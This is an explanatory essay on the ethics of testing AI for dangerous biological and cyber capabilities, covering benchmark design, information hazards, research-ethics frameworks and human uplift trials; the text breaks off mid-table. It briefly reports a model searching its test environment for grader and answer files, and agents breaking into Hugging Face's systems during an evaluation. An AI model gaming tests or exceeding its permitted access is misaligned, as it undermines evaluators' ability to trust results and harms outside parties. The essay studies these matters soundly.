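# The ethics of testing AI for dangerous abilities: dual-use content, consent, and the publication of results

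## Why testing AI for danger raises ethical questions of its own

AI companies, government institutes and university groups test AI systems to find out whether the systems could help someone do serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon, breaking into a hospital's computers or manipulating people on a large scale. The testing itself can also do harm. The ethics of this testing draws on older rules for experiments on people, computer security research and work with dangerous pathogens, but none of them fits exactly.

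Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot could help a beginner grow a virus. The team could write a few hundred exam questions and mark the chatbot's answers, but that requires an accurate answer key, which would also be a study guide for anyone who obtained it. The team could hire virologists to spend a week pushing the chatbot for the most useful help it will give, but the transcripts would then contain that help and the wording that produced it. Or the team could bring beginners into a laboratory, give half of them the chatbot and see who succeeds. This would come closest to answering the question, but it would also train strangers in laboratory technique and expose them to the materials they handle.

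If a test shows that a chatbot is good at teaching people to carry out attacks, publishing the result warns governments but also tells would-be attackers which product to use. Skipping the test is also risky, because the chatbot may go on sale anyway, and its users will then find out what it can do before anyone responsible does.

### Question sets, expert probing and human trials

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can help cause serious harm. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues list the main methods: automated tasks, such as multiple-choice questions; "red-teaming", in which people or other AI models try to draw harmful abilities out of a system; and randomised trials, in which people attempt a task with or without the AI.

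The automated method usually takes the form of a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets testers compare AI systems. A benchmark costs little to rerun on each new model, but it measures the chatbot's knowledge, and a chatbot could know a great deal of virology without being able to guide a beginner through lab work. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities drafted around a conference of more than 100 participants, makes the more general criticism that benchmarks fail to capture the complexities of the real world.

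Experts probing a system can follow up on a partial answer, which a test with fixed questions doesn't allow. But the results depend heavily on who does the probing, and failing to find a dangerous ability is only weak evidence that the system lacks it. Song and colleagues mention a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users put the request in an unusual form, a flaw nobody discovered until after the system's release. They concluded in 2025 that the tests then available could not rule out a given harmful ability.

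An uplift trial measures how much better people perform with an AI system than without it. If 12 of 40 beginners succeed with a chatbot and 8 of 40 succeed with only a search engine, the uplift is 10 percentage points, whatever the chatbot itself scores on exams. The comparison group matters because, as Pannu and colleagues point out, the question is how much a model adds to the risk that existing tools such as search engines already pose. Researchers ran an uplift trial in a working laboratory in 2025–26.

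Governments and worried citizens would most like to know an AI system's uplift, meaning how much it increases a person's ability to cause harm. Measuring uplift directly requires human participants, so the more informative a test is, the more it resembles an experiment on human beings, with all the obligations that brings.

Most outsiders learn the results from a model report, which a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its tests and their results (some companies call it a system card or model card). It is hard to decide how much the report should include. Song and colleagues argue that a company or country may find it in its own interest to tell others when a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, so that they can prepare. They add that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. However, readers need to know something about the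 method to check the finding.

### Dual-use knowledge and information hazards

Dual-use means usable for both legitimate and harmful ends. Taken literally, the term covers most of biology and nearly all of computing, so it is too broad to determine which research needs oversight. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) therefore defined a smaller class, "dual use research of concern". This was research that, on current understanding, one could reasonably expect to yield knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat, with broad potential consequences for public health and safety, agriculture, the environment or national security. The word "directly" excluded the large body of research that might contribute to a weapon only after years of further effort. The policy also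 limited review to fifteen named agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment.

Later versions moved these boundaries. The 2024 policy's definition, quoted in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), replaced "directly misapplied" with misapplied "with no, or only minor, modification". In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the whole scheme. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways (much the same seven as in 2012) and that could have significant negative consequences for society. US policy therefore no longer uses the category of dual-use research of concern, although people who write about AI and biology still do. Pannu and colleagues, for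 example, use the older categories of worrying experiments to work out which abilities of biological AI models deserve testing first.

The 2026 policy does not affect most AI testing. It prohibits purely computational research only if a foreign country, institution or person on an official list of concern is involved, so a set of virology questions or a week in which experts question a chatbot falls outside the ban. However, the policy counts an "information hazard" among the negative consequences that can make an experiment dangerous.

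The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes misinformation because the information must be true. In one of his examples, a burglar knows where a family keeps its money and when they will be back, and this accurate information leaves the family worse off.

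Some information hazards are specific data, such as a blueprint, and others are general ideas whose details a capable reader can work out alone. Bostrom also describes the attention hazard, which arises when someone draws attention to a potent means of harm, even one that is already public. He reasons that a person who wants to do harm has to search among a huge number of possible methods, so anyone who points out the promising ones shortens the search. He concludes that the better defenders are at identifying their own greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

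Much of this applies to AI testing. A benchmark's answer key is a data hazard, and its owners can keep it secret. The sentence "this chatbot helps beginners grow viruses" is an attention hazard even though it contains no data, so editing the technical appendix won't remove the hazard.

Bostrom notes that secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A model report that conspicuously omits its biology results might have a similar effect. Bostrom catalogued the ways in which information can do harm, but expressly declined to estimate how common or serious they are or to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. His paper is not an argument for secrecy, though people sometimes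 cite it as one.

### Rules inherited from research on people

The usual starting point for experiments with human participants in the United States is *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission wrote in 1979 and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes. It sets out three principles.

Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, and protecting those who are less able to. In practice, this requires informed consent, which means that participants are told what the research involves, understand it and voluntarily agree to take part. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximising possible benefits and minimising possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. The commission's examples include the Tuskegee study, which left disadvantaged Black men in the rural American South without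 effective treatment for syphilis so that researchers could observe how the disease progressed. The commission also warned against choosing participants merely because they are easy to recruit, as AI laboratories may be tempted to do with students at nearby universities.

The Belmont Report's discussion of beneficence says that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and that in the course of learning it "persons may be exposed to risk of harm". This is a good short defence of testing AI for danger, but only a partial one, because the commission that wrote the report was thinking mostly of medicine, where the patient bears the main risk and society gains the knowledge. In an uplift trial with a harmless organism, the participants may face very little risk, while the knowledge could endanger people outside the laboratory. The report recognises risks to "society at large", but it gives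 special weight to risks to the immediate subject.

Computer security researchers faced this mismatch before AI testers did. Someone who studies a network of hijacked home computers may never speak to a human being, yet a mistake could disrupt thousands of households. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapted the Belmont principles to such work. It kept all three and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest, under which researchers should check their legal position, be transparent about methods and results, and be accountable for their actions. It also widened the principle of respect for persons to cover individuals who "are not targets of research yet are impacted".

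An ethics review board (in the United States, an institutional review board) is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. Under the federal rules quoted in *The Menlo Report*, a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains either data through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information. Putting exam questions to a chatbot involves no such individual, so a board following that definition could pass over a hazardous benchmark while closely examining a harmless survey of students. *The Menlo Report* proposes asking instead whether the work has the potential to harm humans.

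They therefore want researchers to begin by listing everyone with a stake in the work. Their own list includes people who use the affected systems, the companies that own those systems, law enforcement, society as a whole, and malicious actors. They include malicious actors because criminals also read published research, and a responsible author should think about what criminals will do with it. When a paper reveals a weakness, the outcome depends heavily on timing, since attackers may exploit the weakness before anyone can repair it.

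Two of the framework's principles can conflict. Under the fourth principle, researchers should be transparent about their methods and results, but under beneficence they should also consider whether misuse of those results might outweigh their value. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues leave researchers and their reviewers to balance the two case by case, and they recommend no particular means of enforcement.

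### The mutant flu papers

Biologists had just been through a public fight over that balance. In 2011, as Atanda and colleagues recount, scientists in the United States and the Netherlands independently engineered mutant versions of H5N1, an avian flu virus. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes the virus as highly virulent but poorly transmissible until the experiments made it spread more easily. The same details might help both a laboratory that watches wild flu for dangerous changes and a person who hoped to produce them.

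By this point the experiments were over and the argument was about publication. The researchers could publish everything, publish a redacted version that kept the conclusions but removed the sensitive details, or give the full account only to people with a reason to see it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the federal panel that advised on the studies, revised its position at the end of March 2012, and the studies were published later that year.

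In the same week, the US government issued its 2012 policy on dual-use research, with highly pathogenic avian flu first on its list of agents. The precautions in the policy seem to reflect the dispute. Agencies could settle what a publication would contain, when it would appear and possibly how widely it would be distributed. If that was not enough, they could request voluntary redaction, classify the work or withdraw funding. They also had to check research proposals and progress reports for risks, well before a manuscript was finished.

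Each way of publishing has a drawback that the others avoid. Full publication can't be undone. Redaction prevents other scientists from checking the work, and the gap may draw attention to what was removed. With restricted sharing, someone must decide who deserves access, and everyone else has to take the finding on trust. AI developers now choose among the same options for their test results, or combine them by publishing a summary for everyone and sharing the details with a few. They have one advantage over the flu researchers, because a company can alter a chatbot or take it off the market, but nobody can change a fact about a virus.

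### Whose interests conflict

Four groups of people have a stake in how a team tests its chatbot. Participants want to be safe and to know what they are signing up for, including whether the study concerns weapons. Outsiders, such as the owner of a computer system that a test reaches by accident, don't want anyone to experiment on them without asking. Members of the public need to know how dangerous the product is, in enough detail to judge the developer's reassurances. The people whom an attacker might one day harm have an interest in keeping the attacker from learning the parts of that detail that would help in an attack.

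These claims conflict. Every volunteer who reads a frank consent form learns which ability the team is worried about, including those who drop out the next day. Replacing volunteers with a benchmark spares them but gives the public a weaker measurement. Testing on live systems may give a more realistic answer, but it puts outsiders at risk without giving them a say.

The public and the potential victims are largely the same people. A resident of a large city wants to know whether a chatbot makes an epidemic more likely, but would also rather that the evidence did not help to start one. Both sides in a dispute over publication can therefore claim to speak for that resident. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* records this in the argument over enhanced viruses, where experts on each side invoke the public's well-being. The 2026 ban renewed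 the argument. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the objection of the microbiologists' society ASM that shutting down such broad categories of research would impede the country's response to future outbreaks, which implies that caution could also lead to deaths.

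## Writing test questions that do not teach the harm they measure

A benchmark on a dangerous subject needs questions that show whether an AI system has the dangerous ability without teaching it to readers. The usual solution is a proxy task, a harmless task that requires the same skills as the harmful one. For example, working out why a routine cell culture died takes some of the judgement needed to grow a dangerous virus. A tester learns more from the answer when the two tasks share more of that judgement.

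### From a threat to a set of questions

The best-known public example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Today's models have outgrown it, but the account of its construction in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is still a good guide to the method.

They began with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and through what stages. For biology, the stages ran from choosing an agent, through designing, building and testing it, to releasing it. For computer security, they ran from gathering information about a target to what an intruder does after breaking in.

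Next they chose which knowledge to test at each stage. They concentrated on agents that spread from person to person, where they expected most of the new risk. They asked outside biosecurity experts which areas a public test could safely cover, and they limited questions about the release of pandemic agents to historical cases.

"The WMDP Benchmark" sorts knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general knowledge, such as the fact that ransomware is a kind of malware, and the highest is actual instructions for a weapon. All the questions come from the middle level. Some cover what a person would have to learn before the hazardous part. Others cover a topic close to the hazardous one, or a single component of a weapon that needs several. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the whole set cost more than $200,000.

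The next step was to remove sensitive items, including any under US export controls, which can apply to technical information as well as goods. A virologist checking an answer for accuracy may not notice that it fills a gap in the published literature, so the reviewers also need someone who thinks about misuse. Removing items skews the test, because those removed are usually the most informative about dangerous abilities.

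The last decision is what to release. Li and colleagues published everything because they thought private tests were holding back research into measuring and reducing the risk. Partial release is also possible. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing dangerous abilities across models, makes its software and the score on each item public but lets only approved people see the dual-use prompts and the models' answers. People without approval can recheck the statistics but can't judge the quality of the questions.

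### What a safe question can show

Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows in the right order.

A high test score can overstate how much a chatbot would help with a real project. Suppose a project has ten steps, a chatbot gives correct advice on each step 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that all ten pieces of advice are correct is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the project would fail about two times in three despite the chatbot's 90% test score. A real user might notice a failed step and ask again, which would improve the odds, but a multiple-choice test can't measure that.

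A low overall score may not show that a chatbot is safe. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that fails 75% of a benchmark's questions but gets right the 25% that together amount to fairly complete instructions for one task. The paper's Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark therefore divides broad categories of activity into elements, elements into tasks, and tasks into the queries an attacker might have. Each query leads to the exact prompts that testers type in. Testers can add up the results at any level to see whether the correct answers cluster around one task.

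The hierarchy also includes matters that aren't strictly biological, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection. It covers attackers with little training too, because they are more likely than experts to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a chatbot's help.

Ackerman and colleagues want prompts whose answers an ordinary search would not turn up, so that the test reflects uplift, the help a model gives beyond what people can already find. This design measures something closer to the real danger, but it is less safe because its questions tend to involve the information most worth protecting.

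WMDP could be public largely because much of what it covers was easy to find online, which is also why a high score on it is weak evidence of dangerous ability. An organized list of the tasks in an attack comes close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, even if every prompt is harmless.

There is still little evidence that the hierarchy works. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) ran the prompts through only one frontier model, had people evaluate the responses, and judged the method viable, but they had built the test themselves. Whatever the design, benchmark writers must also reason from past cases, because to Ackerman and colleagues' knowledge none of them has planned or carried out a biological attack.

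### Troubleshooting in the virology laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong but excludes explicitly hazardous material. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, 172 of which require images.

Each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select all the true ones and no false ones. The score is the share of questions answered exactly right. Four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so random guessing would produce a very low score, compared with about 25% on WMDP's four-choice questions.

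The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which Reflection published about its own model, gives results for 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download) on this test and two others from SecureBio. The three tests differ in how closely their subjects relate to weapons.

| Test | Subject | Expert comparison | Beam's score | Beam's rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | 48.5% | 8th |
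| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | Virology methods, without explicitly hazardous material | 21.1% | 52% | Joint 3rd |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of biosecurity concern | 31% | 61% | 1st |

Beam ranks higher as the subject gets closer to danger, so a safe proxy can evidently get the order of models wrong as well as the size of the risk. Testers who had used only the most innocuous of the three tests would have placed Beam just below the middle of the field. Its first place on the pathogen test means little by itself, because the top five models were within one percentage point of each other on 100 questions. But Beam was a point ahead of Kimi K3 on that test, after trailing it by almost 11 points on molecular biology, where Kimi K3 came first.

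Besides secrecy, a reason to use mild proxies is that models may refuse to answer frightening questions. On these three tests, Reflection marked any response that did not match the key as wrong and did not count refusals separately, so a model that refused a question would score the same as one that did not know the answer. Refusals can lower scores substantially. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tested models on commands for computer security tools, and Claude Opus 5 answered only 3,675 of 5,000 questions. It was exactly right on 59.9% of the questions it answered, but on 44.0% of the full set.

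### How much the biology benchmarks tell us

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), the research group Epoch AI compared the three biology benchmarks that developers used most in mid-2025. Ho and Berg judged the Virology Capabilities Test substantially more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench, a broad set of biology research tasks. Many WMDP questions reminded them of a science quiz.

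Ho and Berg object to how the LAB-Bench questions were made. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that one part, ProtocolQA, uses published laboratory protocols in which a step has been altered or removed, and the test-taker has to work out what needs fixing. Ho and Berg doubt that these planted errors resemble real ones, and they point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

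The virology test, by contrast, covers tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is rarely written down. The answers are meant to be impossible to look up, and virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

In June 2025 it was also the only one of the three on which models had not come close to the maximum score. That advantage has been shrinking. Code World Model, which its developer built for programming, scored roughly as well as the human experts. In Reflection's results, several open-weight models scored more than twice the experts' score, led by GLM-5.2 at 56.4%. The test can still measure further improvement, but a model that outscores virologists is no longer unusual.

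In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on chatbots and specialised biology software and found much of it immature, speculative or weak in method and transparency. They thought the available studies suggested that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

Ho and Berg agree with the sceptics that the tests gave no strong evidence that chatbots let amateurs build biological weapons, and that written questions don't measure manual skill or access to a laboratory. But they think the sceptics may overrate both obstacles. Virologists don't single out manual skill as the main barrier, some tacit knowledge isn't manual, and many people already have access to the equipment. Since the tests could not rule out the danger, Ho and Berg consider Anthropic largely justified in adding protections to its Claude Opus 4 model as a precaution.

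So the two sides interpret the benchmarks in much the same way but disagree about what to do when evidence is weak. Laboratory trials with people might settle that disagreement, though more multiple-choice questions won't. The results of such trials have not always been consistent with the benchmark scores.

### Public flaws on closed networks

Computer security testers can build a real target and let the AI system attack it, an option biologists lack. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) contains 430 tasks drawn from known software flaws and hacking competitions. Each task has three phases, in which the model looks for the flaw and explains it, then produces a small demonstration that the flaw is real, and finally attempts a working attack. Any live target runs on an isolated network with no internet access.

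Because the benchmark uses known flaws, it reveals no new way into anyone's computer. But it can't show whether a model would find a flaw nobody knows about, and the model may have read the solution during training. Saebo and colleagues partly address the second problem by hiding a fresh random secret in many of the targets and requiring the model to retrieve it. The model can't pass those tests by repeating a memorised answer, though it can still use a memorised method.

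They also tested their own judgements of hazard, which is rare. Three security experts rated each demonstration from 1 to 4, with 4 meaning that the least work remained to turn it into a real attack. Any two experts gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, and they agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. The researchers then gave models the demonstrations and asked for working attacks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 targets with demonstrations rated 4, compared with 15 without them. With demonstrations rated 3, it succeeded on 17 of 24 targets, compared with 14 without them.

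The ratings are therefore informative, but about one pair of ratings in six differed on whether an item was safe. That is a concern for any team that relies on a single expert to remove hazardous questions. A biology team could hardly run the same check, since it would have to hand out the suspect information and see whether anyone made a weapon with it.

Isolating a test protects outsiders only while the isolation holds. Saebo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

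### Two reasons for keeping questions private

Test owners keep questions private either to stop people from misusing them or to stop models from learning the answers. These aims are easy to treat as one policy because both lead owners to restrict access in the same way.

Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026) keep the full set of VirBench questions private only to stop models from learning the answers. The test, described in *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, has 120 requests to count records in a public virus database, such as the Lassa virus sequences collected in Africa over a given period. Anyone can get the answers from the database's website, but a copy of the full set on the internet could end up in training data and let a model recite them. Researchers can write to the team for access.

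If a test's questions do not teach the harm they measure, it hardly matters who receives them, as long as the recipients keep them off the web. The test's owners can print examples, as Nasri and colleagues do. If the questions leak, the owners can write new ones, and they can publish a set once they retire it.

If a test question would help an attacker, it matters a great deal who receives it, and sharing even one example may be too much. Writing new questions doesn't solve the problem, because the old ones remain dangerous after they are dropped from the test. A leak into training data is also worse than for a harmless question, since it spoils the score and may teach the model what the test was checking for.

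A test owner should therefore state the reason for withholding each item. Otherwise, the rules for hazardous material will keep harmless questions from outsiders who could usefully check them, or a team used to publishing old exams will eventually publish one that contains hazardous material.

Models can also look for the answers during the test. Reflection found that during a DNA design task, Beam searched its test environment for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers. Beam found nothing useful, but the answer key has to stay off the machine where the model works.

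### A danger score as a training target

Benchmarks and training both reward correct answers. Critics object that a good test of a dangerous ability can therefore also be used to increase it.

Li, Suryanto and colleagues intended KaliBench to train models as well as test them, and they show that this can work. It consists of 8,504 plain-language requests, each paired with the correct command for a tool on Kali Linux, an operating system popular with security testers. They set aside 3,504 pairs for training. Software marks the choice of tool and each part of the command separately, without running anything, so giving a model detailed feedback takes little computation. After training, a small model with 8 billion parameters raised its average score from 71.7 to 79.2, about a point below a model with 685 billion parameters. The data and training code are public.

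How much this matters depends on the alternatives. Without hints, training raised the small model's share of exactly correct commands from 19.7% to 32.2%, but the untrained model reached 67.2% when given the tools' official documentation. Anyone who wants a chatbot to operate these tools would do better to give it the manual than to train it. The objection is stronger where no manual exists, which is the situation Ackerman and colleagues want to test.

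Li and colleagues built WMDP partly to develop "unlearning", in which a developer trains a model to lose hazardous knowledge while keeping the rest. Someone with other aims could use the same questions to train a model to score higher, although they would gain little if the questions contain only public information.

Even honest developers can misread a low score. The score is reassuring if nobody trained the model on the test. But if the developer trained the model to lower the score, a low result may mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the model no longer shows it on questions of this type. To find out which, testers need other questions that the developer has not used, which is another reason to keep some questions private.

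The risk that someone will use a test to train a model in the ability it measures probably grows with the number of questions and with how finely a program can score partial success. Thousands of examples with an automatic grader make a good training set, unlike a hundred expert questions marked only right or wrong. For hazardous subjects, the grader may therefore need as much protection as the questions.

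### The people who write and grade the questions

Question writers and graders have to read all this material. Ethics review boards usually don't cover them, because under the federal definition of a human subject they are staff or contractors rather than people under study. *The Menlo Report* is concerned more broadly with anyone whom research affects, which would include them.

Conference rules cover part of the gap. Li, Suryanto and colleagues completed a checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, that included questions about the instructions and pay of crowd workers and about risks to study participants. They answered "not applicable" to both because they had done the manual checking themselves. That answer is reasonable for Linux commands, but a team whose members had spent months reading plans for mass murder could give it too.

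The burden varies with the subject. Material on extremism or manipulation can be distressing to read. A virology question is rarely distressing, but its writer may have information that they can't discuss with colleagues and could get into legal trouble for sharing. Ackerman and colleagues mention their own earlier experiments, which they cannot describe for confidentiality and security reasons.

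As with informed consent, recruits should learn what the subject is and what the worst of it looks like before they accept the work. They should also know what they will have to keep secret and for how long, and whether their names will appear on the publication. They should be able to skip an item or leave without losing pay they have already earned, because a contractor who needs the money isn't otherwise free to object.

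The simplest way to limit exposure is to have fewer people read the material. An exact-match key needs no human grader. For free-form answers, Reflection used a jury of three AI models on several of its biology tests. AI graders make mistakes, though, so people still need to read a sample of the answers. Jin and colleagues found that their AI judge ranked models in roughly the same order as three human experts did, but scored them 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale.

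Another method is to give graders an incomplete marking scheme. For a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a pandemic virus, Reflection's contractor drew up a scheme with 14 indicators and deliberately left out several key ones, so that it could not serve as a guide. This protects the public and spares the grader from having to hold a complete checklist, but a plan loses no marks for a fatal mistake in one of the missing steps.

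Each of these measures makes the test somewhat less accurate. Checking the questions makes it more accurate but exposes them to more people, as when Li and colleagues had two outside experts review every WMDP question.

### What the ethics statements promise

Papers on cyber benchmarks now commonly include an ethics statement. A fair way to judge one is to ask whether each safeguard it describes would hinder someone who chose to ignore it.

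Saebo and colleagues concede that criminals could use CyberDualEval to practise attacks or to test jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's refusals. They offer a licence, restrictions on intended use, and warnings against unauthorised testing, none of which would stop a criminal. They also promise not to release any trained model, but their study evaluated other developers' models, so they give up little by promising this. Elsewhere they suggest that future researchers use the benchmark to develop jailbreaks for cybersecurity. Defenders may well need that work, but the ethics statement lists this use as a danger.

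The benchmark has real safeguards, since it uses known flaws and an isolated network. These appear in the description of the method but not in the ethics statement.

The KaliBench statement is stronger in one respect, because it describes limits on the content that anyone can check by opening the files. Li, Suryanto and colleagues point out that their data come mainly from public documentation and cover single commands rather than whole attacks. The non-commercial licence is a much weaker safeguard, since it restrains few people outside companies with lawyers. They also argue, correctly, that the benchmark introduces no new attack techniques, but they leave out their finding that training on the data makes a small model better at using attack tools. The comparison with the manual would have been a good answer to that concern, and they had the numbers for it.

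Controlled access, as in *FUSE*, passes the test in principle, because someone has to give approval before a stranger sees the prompts. The level of protection depends on who that person is and what they check.

The NeurIPS checklist does little to push authors towards firmer measures. It has a question on safeguards for material with a high risk of misuse, but a good-faith effort is enough under the guidance, which lists usage guidelines as an example of a safeguard. Reviewers could also ask each team to state in one sentence which measure would still work against a dishonest reader.

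## Trials in which people attempt risky tasks with AI help

Several chatbots now outscore virologists on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, but those tests don't include the person who would use the chatbot. A beginner has to think of the right question, notice when the answer is wrong and carry out the advice by hand. An uplift trial measures how well people do all three.

Researchers recruit people at the skill level they are worried about, usually novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets an AI system and the internet, and the control group gets only the internet. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only in their access to AI. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders mark the work without knowing which group produced it.

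Testing a chatbot alone on a set of questions can't measure uplift, because users may fail to use what it knows or may add to it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared chatbots working alone with novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, the chatbots alone scored 49.2% and the novices with chatbots scored 25.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very hard questions, the novices scored 27.8% and the best chatbot alone scored 21.1%, though a few participants had found questions from that exam online.

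### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public laboratory trial so far. It published the trial in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues). Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in 39 four-hour sessions at a biosafety level 2 laboratory, the second of four levels of containment. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The 77 people in the AI group could use any chatbot from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. For the other 76, the researchers blocked chatbots on the study's devices and network.

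The five tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring liquids, the next three were the core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus, and the last was measuring a quantity of RNA. The biological materials were harmless stand-ins. The cells had tested negative for human pathogens, the bacteria were a safe laboratory strain, and the virus does not cause disease. The tasks were separate exercises, so nobody carried a single project through all the steps.

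Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. On average, the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

Because there were few completions to compare, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest reduction in success to more than a doubling, but the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. These analyses came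 after the main result and deserve less weight, but the AI group did better in all of them.

The chatbots gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly. People with AI sent their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as those from people without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

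Advarra, a commercial ethics review board, approved the protocol for Active Site's trial and every amendment to it. Participants gave written consent and completed safety training online and in person before they started. The researchers registered the trial's design publicly in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering outcome later. After the laboratory work had ended, they lowered the yield that counted as success in virus production to match what their own staff could achieve with the amounts supplied, but they did not yet know who had been in which group.

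The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that monitor conversations and block hazardous content. A trial with the classifiers on would measure their effect as well as the model's abilities. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues for giving "trusted parties" access without classifiers in limited cases, to find out the most a model can do. Active Site's participants were mostly undergraduates who had answered advertisements. They could use the chatbots only during sessions and on the study's devices, which blocked email and messaging.

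An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of its ten members represented funders of the trial: Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the work. The funders had no authority over the design, but through these members they had a say in whether the results were published.

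### Trials on screens, on paper and in smaller laboratories

Zhang and colleagues used chatbots of the same generation and found a large effect. Their 57 participants worked at computers on eight sets of biology tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI over two months. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one coding task each, either with or without AI. Access to chatbots raised accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16.

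On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it. The exception was a long virology design exercise, on which the AI group did slightly worse. The researchers suspect this was because they had given all participants the key scientific paper, which left less for a chatbot to add.

They also report that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the chatbots' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered anyone. But that figure comes from AI analysis of participants' written comments, and the fact that someone didn't mention safeguards is weak evidence that the safeguards did not work.

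Models from mid-2025 roughly quadrupled novices' odds of answering correctly on written tests but had no detectable effect on whether novices could complete the laboratory work. These results are compatible because laboratory work requires more than correct answers. They suggest that a policy based on written tests alone would overstate what beginners could do with those models. The models are now several generations old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

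Two smaller laboratory trials came earlier. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people attempted basic procedures, and found no sign of uplift because everyone did surprisingly well. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a harmless precursor of insulin. Three of the five with ChatGPT and one of the five without it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, four with ChatGPT and three without it had finished, and chemical analysis confirmed the product for three and two of them, respectively. An expert helped anyone who got stuck, so even these small differences are hard to interpret.

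In other studies, participants only write plans for how an attacker would proceed, and experts score the plans. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these studies for Amazon, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that study and summarises the earlier ones.

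| Study | Participants | AI tested | Result |
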